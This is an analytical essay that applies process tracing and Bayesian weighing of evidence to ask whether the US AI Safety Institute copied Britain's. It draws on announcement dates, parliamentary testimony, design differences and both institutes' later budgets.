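In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs among several hundred peoples and argued from the number of matching cases that certain customs tended to go together. Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics, asked how many of these peoples had taken their customs from a common source. Ten tribes that inherited a custom from the same ancestors provide only one piece of evidence about what causes it. Political scientists who compare countries still call this Galton's problem (Braun and Gilardi 2006).

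The same difficulty affects the AI institutes. Several governments have set one up since 2023. If most of them were following Britain, the list contains one independent decision and several copies, which is weak evidence that powerful models lead governments to create testing bodies.

Similarity between two institutes does not prove that one copied the other. Gilardi (2016) separates convergence, in which policies become more similar, from diffusion, which concerns how governments arrived at those policies. Two governments worried about the same models from the same companies would both need machine-learning staff, agreements with developers and help from security agencies. Stronger evidence of copying is a shared feature that the work does not require, such as an odd phrase in the mission or an unusual division of tasks.

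Announcement dates can mislead too, because officials usually decide on a policy well before they announce it, and may not announce policies in the order they were decided. The White House had said in September 2023 that it was working on an executive order, so Sunak may have hurried to speak before Biden signed it. In that case, the UK was reacting to the US even though it announced first.

### Five accounts of the American institute

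There are five main explanations for the American decision:

- **Copying.** The United States set up its institute because Britain was setting one up.
- **Home politics.** The institute came out of the same American politics as Executive Order 14110, including the companies' promises of July 2023 and NIST's earlier work on AI risk. The administration would have created it without a British example.
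- **Common alarm.** OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March alarmed both governments, and each concluded that it needed its own testers.
- **Joint planning.** American and British officials designed the two institutes as a pair before either government announced one.
- **Rivalry.** The administration acted because it did not want Britain to upstage it at Bletchley on a technology that American companies led.

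The explanations differ in what they imply would have happened if Britain had never planned an institute. If domestic politics or shared alarm explains the American decision, the United States would have created one at about the same time anyway. If the cause was copying or rivalry, it would have done so later or not at all. If the two governments planned together, the American institute was part of a shared decision, and neither was simply following the other.

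Each account also leads to different expectations about the evidence.

| Account | Dates | Internal papers | Design | Public statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | American plans begin after officials learn of the British one | Officials describe the British plan and recommend following it | Shares features that the work does not require | Officials credit Britain or avoid the subject |
| Home politics | American plans begin before officials know of the British one, and keep pace with the order | Drafts propose a testing body and hardly mention Britain | Fits NIST and American concerns such as civil rights | Officials credit the president's order |
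| Common alarm | Both governments start work soon after GPT-4, and others do so independently | Officials concentrate on the new models and their dangers | Similar aims, different structures | Officials talk about the technology |
| Joint planning | Both plans develop over the same weeks | The governments exchange drafts and agree on announcements | Officials match or divide the tasks | Each government names the other as a partner from the start |
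| Rivalry | Americans speed up as the summit approaches | Officials discuss publicity, credit and leadership | Little detail at first | Officials stress American leadership |

The facts that are easiest to establish are often the least useful for telling copying from a parallel response. The two announcements would probably have come close together whether or not one government had copied the other, because the summit gave both an occasion for one. Both institutes would have tested frontier models, since the summit was about those models. Allied governments would have praised each other's plans wherever the plans came from. American officials would probably have cited Biden's order even if they had taken the idea from the UK, because politicians rarely boast about copying a foreign government.

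The order of the announcements is only slightly better evidence. If the Americans were copying Britain or reacting to it, they would almost certainly have announced second. If the governments were acting separately, there was still about an even chance that the Americans would announce second. The fact that they announced second therefore favours copying over common alarm by a factor of only about two, which is weak evidence.

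The accounts can also each be partly true. Alarm over GPT-4 probably helped bring about Biden's order, and Britain might have supplied only the name or the date of an institute that Washington already wanted. It therefore helps to ask separately why the American institute existed, why it had that name, and why the announcement came when it did. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman 2017) recommends wording rival explanations so that only one can be true, for instance by asking which cause was the main one. Otherwise evidence for one has little bearing on the others.

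### Clues and what they can prove

With only two governments to compare, the usual method is *process tracing*, the close examination of evidence from within a single case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, argues that it starts with careful description. Before asking why the Americans acted, a researcher has to establish what each government knew and had decided at a series of moments. Collier then sorts clues by whether they are necessary and whether they are sufficient to confirm an explanation.

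A *hoop test* looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If the United States copied Britain, somebody with influence over the American decision must have known about the British plan beforehand. If the administration settled on its institute before anyone there had heard of the British one, it didn't copy. But passing the test is only weak evidence of copying, because American and British officials talk so often that they would probably have known of each other's plans anyway.

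A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that only one explanation can account for. If a Commerce Department memo from mid-October 2023 recommended "an institute on the British model", it would come close to proving that the Americans copied. Not finding such a memo would prove little, because an official can pick up an idea in a conversation that nobody writes down, and many of the relevant papers are still closed. Under American law, the public generally cannot request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, which for Biden is January 2030.

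Collier's other two categories are the weakest and strongest kinds of evidence. A *straw in the wind*, such as a visit by American officials to the British taskforce, slightly favours one explanation but neither confirms nor eliminates it. A *doubly decisive* clue confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. A reliable record of the meeting at which officials chose to create the institute, including all their reasons, might do this, but historians rarely find such records.

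Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly. Mahoney adds that when a researcher has serious doubts about a hoop or smoking-gun test, its result counts only as straw-in-the-wind evidence. For example, a researcher might doubt that officials learned of a plan on the date they later remembered.

### Weighing the clues

Fairfield and Charman would drop the named tests, because clues differ in strength by degrees. They prefer Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Its "odds form" compares two explanations at a time. In words:

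*odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clue if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. In symbols:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

H₁ and H₂ are the two explanations, E is the clue, and the vertical bar means "given". All the probabilities also depend on what the researcher already knows, which Fairfield and Charman write as an additional term, *I*.

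Suppose that copying and common alarm seem equally likely at first. Suppose also, with invented figures, that officials would have written the memo about the British model in 30 per cent of cases if they were copying and in 1 per cent if they were responding to common alarm. The likelihood ratio is 30, so finding the memo would raise the odds from even to 30 to 1 in favour of copying, a probability of about 97 per cent. The memo would be strong evidence even though most governments that copied would never have written it.

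If a researcher searches every file and finds no memo, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.7, which lowers the probability of copying from 50 per cent to about 41 per cent. If outsiders have only a one in ten chance of seeing such a memo when it exists, the ratio for finding none in the public record is 0.97 ÷ 0.999, and the probability falls by less than one percentage point.

A clue that fits both explanations may still favour one of them. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, illustrate this with Australia's climate policy. John Howard's government resisted ratifying the Kyoto climate treaty and pointed to America's absence from it. We would expect this if countries hold back when others do not do their share. But a pro-business government might also have used America's absence as an excuse, so the clue is only weak evidence that Australia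 was responding to the United States. Labor ratified the treaty after winning the 2007 election, while the United States was still outside it, which is much easier to explain by domestic politics.

Fairfield and Charman advise treating a public statement as evidence that a particular person said something, without assuming that it is true. A British minister has a reason to say that the Americans followed Britain whether or not they did. The same remark from an American official who had nothing to gain by it would be stronger evidence.

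Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of a clue in decibels, like sound. They multiply the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio by ten, so a researcher can add the figures for separate clues instead of multiplying ratios. A ratio of 2, roughly what the order of the announcements provides, is 3 decibels, about the smallest change in loudness a person can notice. The imaginary memo provides about 15 decibels, and they suggest reserving the word "decisive" for around 30, a ratio of 1,000. They admit that any numbers for political evidence are partly arbitrary, but two people who disagree can at least see which clue they disagree about.

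The most dangerous mistake in adding up clues is to count the same one twice. The ratio for a second clue has to take the first into account:

P(E₂ | H₁, E₁) / P(E₂ | H₂, E₁)

Suppose that a speech, a fact sheet and a press release all credit the president's order, and that each would be twice as likely to do so under home politics as under copying. If the three were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a researcher who started with even odds would put the probability of home politics at 89 per cent. But if officials wrote all three from the same talking points, the second and third would probably match the first whichever explanation is true. Their ratios would then be close to 1, the combined ratio would still be about 2, and the probability would be only about 67 per cent.

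## The evidence on whether Washington copied London

American officials knew about the British plan for an AI Safety Institute well before Sunak announced it, so they could have copied it. There is less evidence on whether they did, and much of the argument that they didn't relies on a remark an unnamed British official made to Bloomberg during the Bletchley summit.

### What Washington knew, and when

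Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, and Raimondo announced the American one six days later, on 1 November. That was enough time to prepare her announcement, since she named no director, budget or opening date. Three months later, when she appointed the first leaders, the Commerce Department still wrote that the institute "will be established". This might be a sign of hurried copying, but officials might equally have been planning the institute already and announced it early to suit the summit.

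Anyone in Washington who followed the British technology press had three weeks' notice of the British plan, rather than six days. On 11 October, IT Brief UK's *Downing Street eyes creation of 'AI Safety Institute' amidst risks* (2023) reported that Sunak's office was considering an AI safety institute and that his officials were travelling abroad to win support for a statement on AI risks. According to *Downing Street to pitch AI Safety Institute at global summit* (Alvarez Pineiro, 2023), the institute would grow out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and help governments judge the risks that frontier models posed to national security.

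The relevant officials probably had longer. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that his team had been in close contact with the White House and the Commerce Department, at first weekly and then daily (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He had started work in the British technology department about ten weeks earlier.

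Copying therefore passes the hoop test, which proves little between two close allies.

Some of the American preparation must have begun before Sunak spoke. By 2 November NIST had invited partners to join the consortium through a notice in the Federal Register and scheduled a workshop for 17 November. Officials first had to settle the consortium's subjects, the contributions they wanted and the legal agreement, which is hard to do in six days. However, NIST also needed the consortium to carry out Biden's order, so staff may have prepared it for that purpose and attached it to the institute at the end.

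British officials gave two accounts of when the United States told them about its planned institute. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2 November 2023) reported a British official as saying that the United States had told Britain of its plans "months ago", and that the announcement was planned to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements. But six days later Emran Mian, a senior civil servant in the technology department, told MPs that the United States had "confirmed shortly before the summit" that it would create an institute.

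Both accounts could be true if the Americans mentioned a plan in the summer and confirmed it in October. Mian's evidence carries more weight because he gave it in public, under his own name, to a committee that could call him back. In his account, the Americans had much less of a head start.

The unnamed British official's motives are unclear. The remark is more believable because an official who wanted credit for Britain would have said that the Americans had followed Sunak's lead, and this one said nearly the opposite. But journalists were asking that day whether the Americans had spoiled Sunak's summit, and it was convenient to answer that they had told Britain months earlier, even if the plan had been vague.

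The remark would not rule out copying even if it were exact. "Months ago", said in early November, probably means September or earlier. The British taskforce had existed since April, and Clifford told MPs that Sunak had announced during the summer that three leading developers would give it access to their models. American officials could have got the idea for their own institute from the taskforce by September.

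### American proposals before October 2023

On 20 April 2023, four days before Sunak and Donelan announced the taskforce's £100 million, Anthropic published a plan for government testing of AI models in the United States. *An AI Policy Tool for Today* argued that governments need to measure what AI systems can do before they can regulate them well, and that NIST should do the measuring.

In *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), a memo for the congressional subcommittees that set NIST's budget, Anthropic asked for 22 more posts and $15 million more than in 2023. This would have doubled the number of people working on AI at NIST. Anthropic complained that Congress had last fully met the agency's requests for AI staff and money in the 2020 budget.

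Anthropic's main proposal was a voluntary testbed for language models, run centrally by NIST and patterned on its face recognition trials. Developers would use it to find risks before releasing a model and to compare their systems with the best available. Anthropic also wanted NIST to check whether existing tests were scientifically valid, write standards for finding vulnerabilities, keep its risk framework up to date and work with allies on international standards.

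This memo contains much of what Raimondo announced six months later, including voluntary testing, the choice of NIST and cooperation with allies. However, Anthropic did not propose a new institute, and the memo barely covers national security. As a company's request to Congress, it also does not show what officials were planning. When Congress first funded the institute in 2024, it provided up to $10 million, the same amount Anthropic had wanted to add to NIST's own request of $5 million, though this may well be a coincidence.

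Other proposals that spring were more ambitious. VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost* contrasted the memo with calls for an international AI agency, a new system of regulation and a temporary halt to development. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, told VentureBeat that funding NIST was something "we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild". In May Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent licensing body, and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began a series of private forums on AI with company heads and other experts. These plans show that Washington was discussing new AI institutions throughout 2023, but a licensing agency would have been a regulator, and the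 institute was never one.

The National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advises the president, was closer to Anthropic's position. Its first annual report, that May, recommended funding NIST's work on AI. When another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked for advice on holding AI developers accountable, Anthropic replied that there was no robust and comprehensive process for evaluating advanced systems. Its recommendations, in *Charting a Path to AI Accountability*, began with funding for research on better evaluations.

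By the spring of 2023, the administration had accepted the principle of testing before release. On 4 May, the day Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the White House wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) that companies must make sure their products are safe before deploying them or making them public. The White House also backed an event that August at the DEF CON hackers' conference in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. The British government did not promise government testing before release until the summer at the earliest.

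All this supports the domestic-politics explanation, but Biden's order never mentions an institute, although it creates several other bodies. That is a little surprising if the White House had decided on one months earlier. Officials may have saved the news for Harris's trip, or thought that Raimondo could act without the order. Drafts of the order might show whether anyone proposed an institute and dropped it, but they are not yet public.

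The April memo is also hard to treat as purely American. To support its claim that governments had fallen behind, Anthropic cited *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a 2021 paper by Clark and Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge. By October 2023 Anthropic was negotiating with the British taskforce over access to its models while lobbying for testing in Washington. Both governments were hearing similar advice from the same small group of specialists, so their plans might have matched even if neither had looked at the other's.

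### Alarm on both sides of the Atlantic

Clifford's evidence is the best account of the alarm in London. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, reportedly after spending about $60 million on training, and then tested it for six months. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody could predict what they would be able to do, and he doubted that OpenAI would wait six months again now that it had serious competitors.

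Clifford told MPs that the order and the British government's work used a "very similar vocabulary or taxonomy of risks", particularly on misuse and the control of AI systems. Both governments also concluded that companies should not be the only ones to check their own models.

Other governments were alarmed too, and if alarm had been enough, the European Union, Japan or Canada might have set up a testing institute by the autumn of 2023. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, the British and American governments announced theirs in November 2023 and five other jurisdictions followed. Those two governments arguably had more reason to act early, since almost all the leading developers were in the United States or London. Even so, alarm can explain why both wanted testers in 2023 much better than why they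 announced them in the same week.

### Rivalry over the summit

The press immediately noticed that the Americans had drawn attention away from Sunak. Bloomberg reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to allow more press attention, and that her team was pleased with the coverage. Anand Menon, director of the research group UK in a Changing Europe, said that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing of its announcements insensitive.

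Sunak needed American support more than Biden needed the summit. On a visit to Washington in June, he had sought Biden's backing to host it. British AI companies had attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American total. The Biden administration regarded AI as an American industry, so it had a reason not to let Britain make the most prominent announcement of the week.

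The two governments denied any tension, and Sunak welcomed the American institute at his closing press conference. "That was what we wanted to achieve at this summit", he said of the Americans' wish to work closely with his government. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023), an article for the British think tank the Institute for Government, noted the debate about whether Britain had been upstaged but judged the summit a success. Gill thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" British hopes of global leadership.

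Rivalry would explain why the Americans announced so few details, and why they spoke on 1 November, the day before the British launch. It explains the institute itself less convincingly. Harris already had the order, commitments on military AI and rules for the government's own use of the technology to talk about, so she could have had publicity without committing the Commerce Department to run a new office for years.

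### How officials explained it

NIST's notice of 2 November linked the institute to both Biden's order and the British summit. In a single sentence of her speech, Raimondo welcomed the British launch and announced that the United States would create "its own" institute. This could be an admission that Britain had the idea, but it was also the polite thing to say to a host, and her stated reason for creating the institute was Biden's order.

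Kelly, the first director, later discussed her part in the order on the EqualAI podcast episode *How will the US AI Safety Institute lead the US and globe*. This modestly supports the explanation that the institute grew out of domestic politics, since Biden's advisers saw it as a continuation of their own work. But they might have seen it that way even if someone had suggested the institute's form after a trip to London.

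British ministers said their institute was the first, but did not claim that Washington had copied it. Donelan later told MPs that her department's taskforce had become "the world's first AI institute" and could already evaluate models, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In April 2024 she told TIME that she saw Britain and the United States as the driving force in what would become a network of institutes. These were good opportunities to say that the Americans had followed her government, if she believed it, but she may have kept quiet out of tact because she was working with Raimondo on a partnership.

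Washington sometimes influenced London. Clifford told MPs that Sunak's team invited to the session on testing the companies it called "the White House seven", which had signed the first American commitments in July, and added the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company. The British used an American list to decide whom to ask for access to models. Mian said his department was studying Biden's order in detail and had things to learn from it.

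### The two institutes at birth

If the Americans had copied the British institute closely, the two should have looked alike when they began. They mostly did not.

| | UK institute, November 2023 | US institute, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Budget | £100 million over two financial years, with funding at that level promised to the end of the decade | None announced |
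| Staff | A chair, an advisory board and researchers already at work | None named |
| Powers over companies | None | None |
| Main work | Testing models and researching how to test them | Standards, guidance and test environments, with some testing of its own |
| Access to models | Promised by three developers, with the terms still under negotiation | No agreements of its own |
| Guidance for regulators | Undecided | Planned from the start |
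| Name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |

The British government also published its plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, for the launch, whereas Raimondo published the American strategic vision six months later.

Clifford described the access agreements as hugely complex because of the companies' concerns about trade secrets and security. The British did not ask for the models' weights, since they wanted to test models in the form the public would use. They obtained what he called "logging-free access", so that developers could not use the testers' questions in future versions of a model. Any government testers would face these problems, and the Americans could have learned a lot from the practical British solutions, but nothing in the November announcements suggests that they had.

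The institutes differed most clearly in their relationship with regulators. The White House wanted the American institute to write guidance for regulators. When Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Mian whether the British institute would do the same, Mian said it was "slightly too early" for a definitive answer. Clark complained that Britain claimed to be ahead but was behind on this point. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also described the institutes as different and complementary, with the Americans concentrating on putting policy into practice and the British on the frontier of research.

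The features the two institutes shared, such as the reliance on voluntary agreements, were mostly ones the work required. Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* reported that policymakers expected the two to work closely, perhaps exchanging information about the risks of each other's models, but a plan to cooperate is little evidence of where the idea came from.

The name is the exception, because the Americans did not need it. NIST usually calls its units laboratories, centres or programmes, and an institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology is awkward. NIST's staff also wrote more often about "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI than about "safety", while Sunak had been promoting a summit on AI safety since June. Journalists were using the British name three weeks before Raimondo announced the American institute. Either the Americans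 took the name from London or the two governments agreed to use it.

Washington may also have chosen the same name to make the two institutes look like natural partners, since Raimondo was already promising a partnership.

### The two institutes in 2026

By the time the governments signed their memorandum in April 2024, Donelan was inviting the Americans to learn from Britain's institute. Over the following months, the American institute moved towards the British way of working. It hired specialists in dangerous capabilities, signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran its tests on Inspect, the British platform. This is the best evidence that Britain influenced the American institute, but it concerns how the institute developed after Raimondo founded it. The Americans may also have adopted these methods because they found no other way to test models well.

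In 2026 the institutes had similar jobs but very different resources. Transformer reported in July that the British institute had almost six times the American one's funding and more than three times its staff. In November the Associated Press put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The ratios differ because Transformer added half of the two-year loan to the $10 million appropriation, for a total of $15 million, while the Associated Press counted only the appropriation. A British budget of about $85 million would fit both reports, since it is 5.7 times the larger sum and 8.5 times the smaller. The six-to-one ratio is a better guide to what the testers could spend in 2026, but the eight-to-one ratio better reflects the lasting commitment because the loan will run out.

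The gap affects what the institutes achieve. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the British institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute's staff found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, attributed its success to early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. He is not neutral, but the companies' documents also suggest that the institute has been successful. Transformer found that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both listed vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the Americans.

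The British institute also has better connections within its government. Transformer reported that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advised the prime minister on AI, and that its staff contributed to regulation and worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the United States should be able to do what the British institute does. Transformer's reporter doubted that simply copying it would work, partly because the two governments work differently. That American specialists were still recommending the British model in 2026 suggests their government copied little of it in 2023.

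### What scholars and analysts conclude

Analysts generally credit Britain with the model, though few have tried to establish how Washington made its decision. IAPS groups the British, American and Japanese institutes into a "first wave" because all three are technical government bodies that have a clear mandate on advanced AI, focus on safety evaluations and lack regulatory powers. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the think tank's report, wrote that the British process that led to Bletchley had "heavily influenced" all three.

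The evidence supports this careful wording. The process leading to Bletchley includes the taskforce, months of talks between officials, and the summit itself, which gave the Americans an audience and a date. All of that could have heavily influenced an administration that already wanted its own testing office. Since the claim also covers the British institute, it can't mean simply that the other institutes were copies of the British one.

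In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa, a law professor at the University of Nottingham, credits Britain with creating a new institutional model and lists seven institutes founded after Britain's, beginning with the American one. Her list shows the order of events but does not show that each government acted because of Britain. Japan's institute, which followed in early 2024, is probably a better example of the model spreading than the American one, because Japanese officials had seen two governments adopt it and had been at Bletchley themselves.

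Rachovitsa's article also gives a reason not to rely on the order of events to judge whether Washington copied London. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, four months before the United States did, but Rachovitsa argues that Britain was aligning itself with the priorities of the new American administration, which had made clear that it disliked the word.

### Weighing the evidence with numbers

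Fairfield and Charman's method requires mutually exclusive explanations. One way to get them is to ask whether the United States would have set up an office to test frontier models by the end of 2024 if Britain had never planned one. The answer is no if the main cause was copying or rivalry, and yes if it was domestic politics or shared alarm.

Joint planning does not fit neatly into either answer. The governments clearly coordinated their announcements, but Mian's evidence suggests that they did not design the institutes together. A week after the summit, he still referred to the institution that the Americans "may create" and said the two sides were "picking up the conversation" about how they would collaborate. The calculation therefore leaves out joint planning, and so slightly overstates the probability of the other two answers.

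Each number in the table is a guess at how many times more likely a clue would be if the answer were no than if it were yes. A number below one means the clue favours yes.

| Clue | Ratio | Reason for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| The Americans announced second | 2 | Followers nearly always come second; independent governments do so about half the time |
| Americans had already proposed testing at NIST | 0.5 | Expected if the institute had American roots, possible anyway |
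| The order omits the institute, and the announcement had few details | 1.5 | Suggests a late decision, though officials may have saved the news for the summit |
| The names match | 2 | A follower would probably use the name, but officials could have given it to an office they already wanted |
| The institutes had different work at birth | 0.5 | A follower would probably have imitated more |
| A British official said the Americans had told London "months ago" | 0.2 | Much more likely if the Americans had a plan of their own |

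The table leaves out the statements crediting Biden's order, because their ratio is close to 1.

Starting from even odds, the first five clues give odds of 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, or a 60 per cent probability that the Americans would not have acted without Britain. The sixth clue, an anonymous remark, reduces the odds to 0.3, or 23 per cent. The conclusion that the Americans probably would have acted anyway therefore depends on that one remark.

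The result also depends on how much we trust that remark. A ratio of 0.2 means that the official was five times as likely to make it if the American plan was independent. If the official was only twice as likely to, either to protect Sunak from embarrassment or because the Americans had taken their idea from the taskforce, the ratio is 0.5 and the probability that the Americans followed rises to 43 per cent. If the remark is not evidence either way, the probability returns to 60 per cent.

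Any of the other ratios would have to be wrong by a factor of more than three to reverse the result. For example, the ratio for the name would have to be nearly 7 instead of 2. That would be reasonable only if American officials were very unlikely to give their own plan a British name, which is hard to believe when they were speaking to the British every day and wanted a partnership. An error that large is much easier to imagine for the official's remark, because we do not know who made the remark, what they had been told, or how definite the plan was.

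The evidence on the name is firmer, and it suggests that the Americans borrowed it from Britain or agreed on it with Britain. If they had chosen a name without reference to Britain, they might have arrived at "AI Safety Institute" one time in ten. If they had borrowed or agreed on it, a match would be almost certain. Starting from even odds, that roughly tenfold difference gives a 91 per cent probability that the name was borrowed or agreed on. If the phrase was obvious enough in 2023 that they would have chosen it independently one time in three, the probability is still 75 per cent.

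A dated document, used in place of the official's remark, could do much more to settle whether Washington followed London. Suppose researchers found a Commerce Department paper from the summer of 2023 that planned a testing institute and took nothing from the British taskforce, and suppose such a paper was 30 times as likely to exist if the Americans were acting independently. The probability that they followed Britain would fall to about 5 per cent. Suppose instead that researchers found nobody in the department had raised the idea until after the British press reports of 11 October, and that this was 20 times as likely if the Americans were following Britain. The probability would then rise to about 97 per cent.
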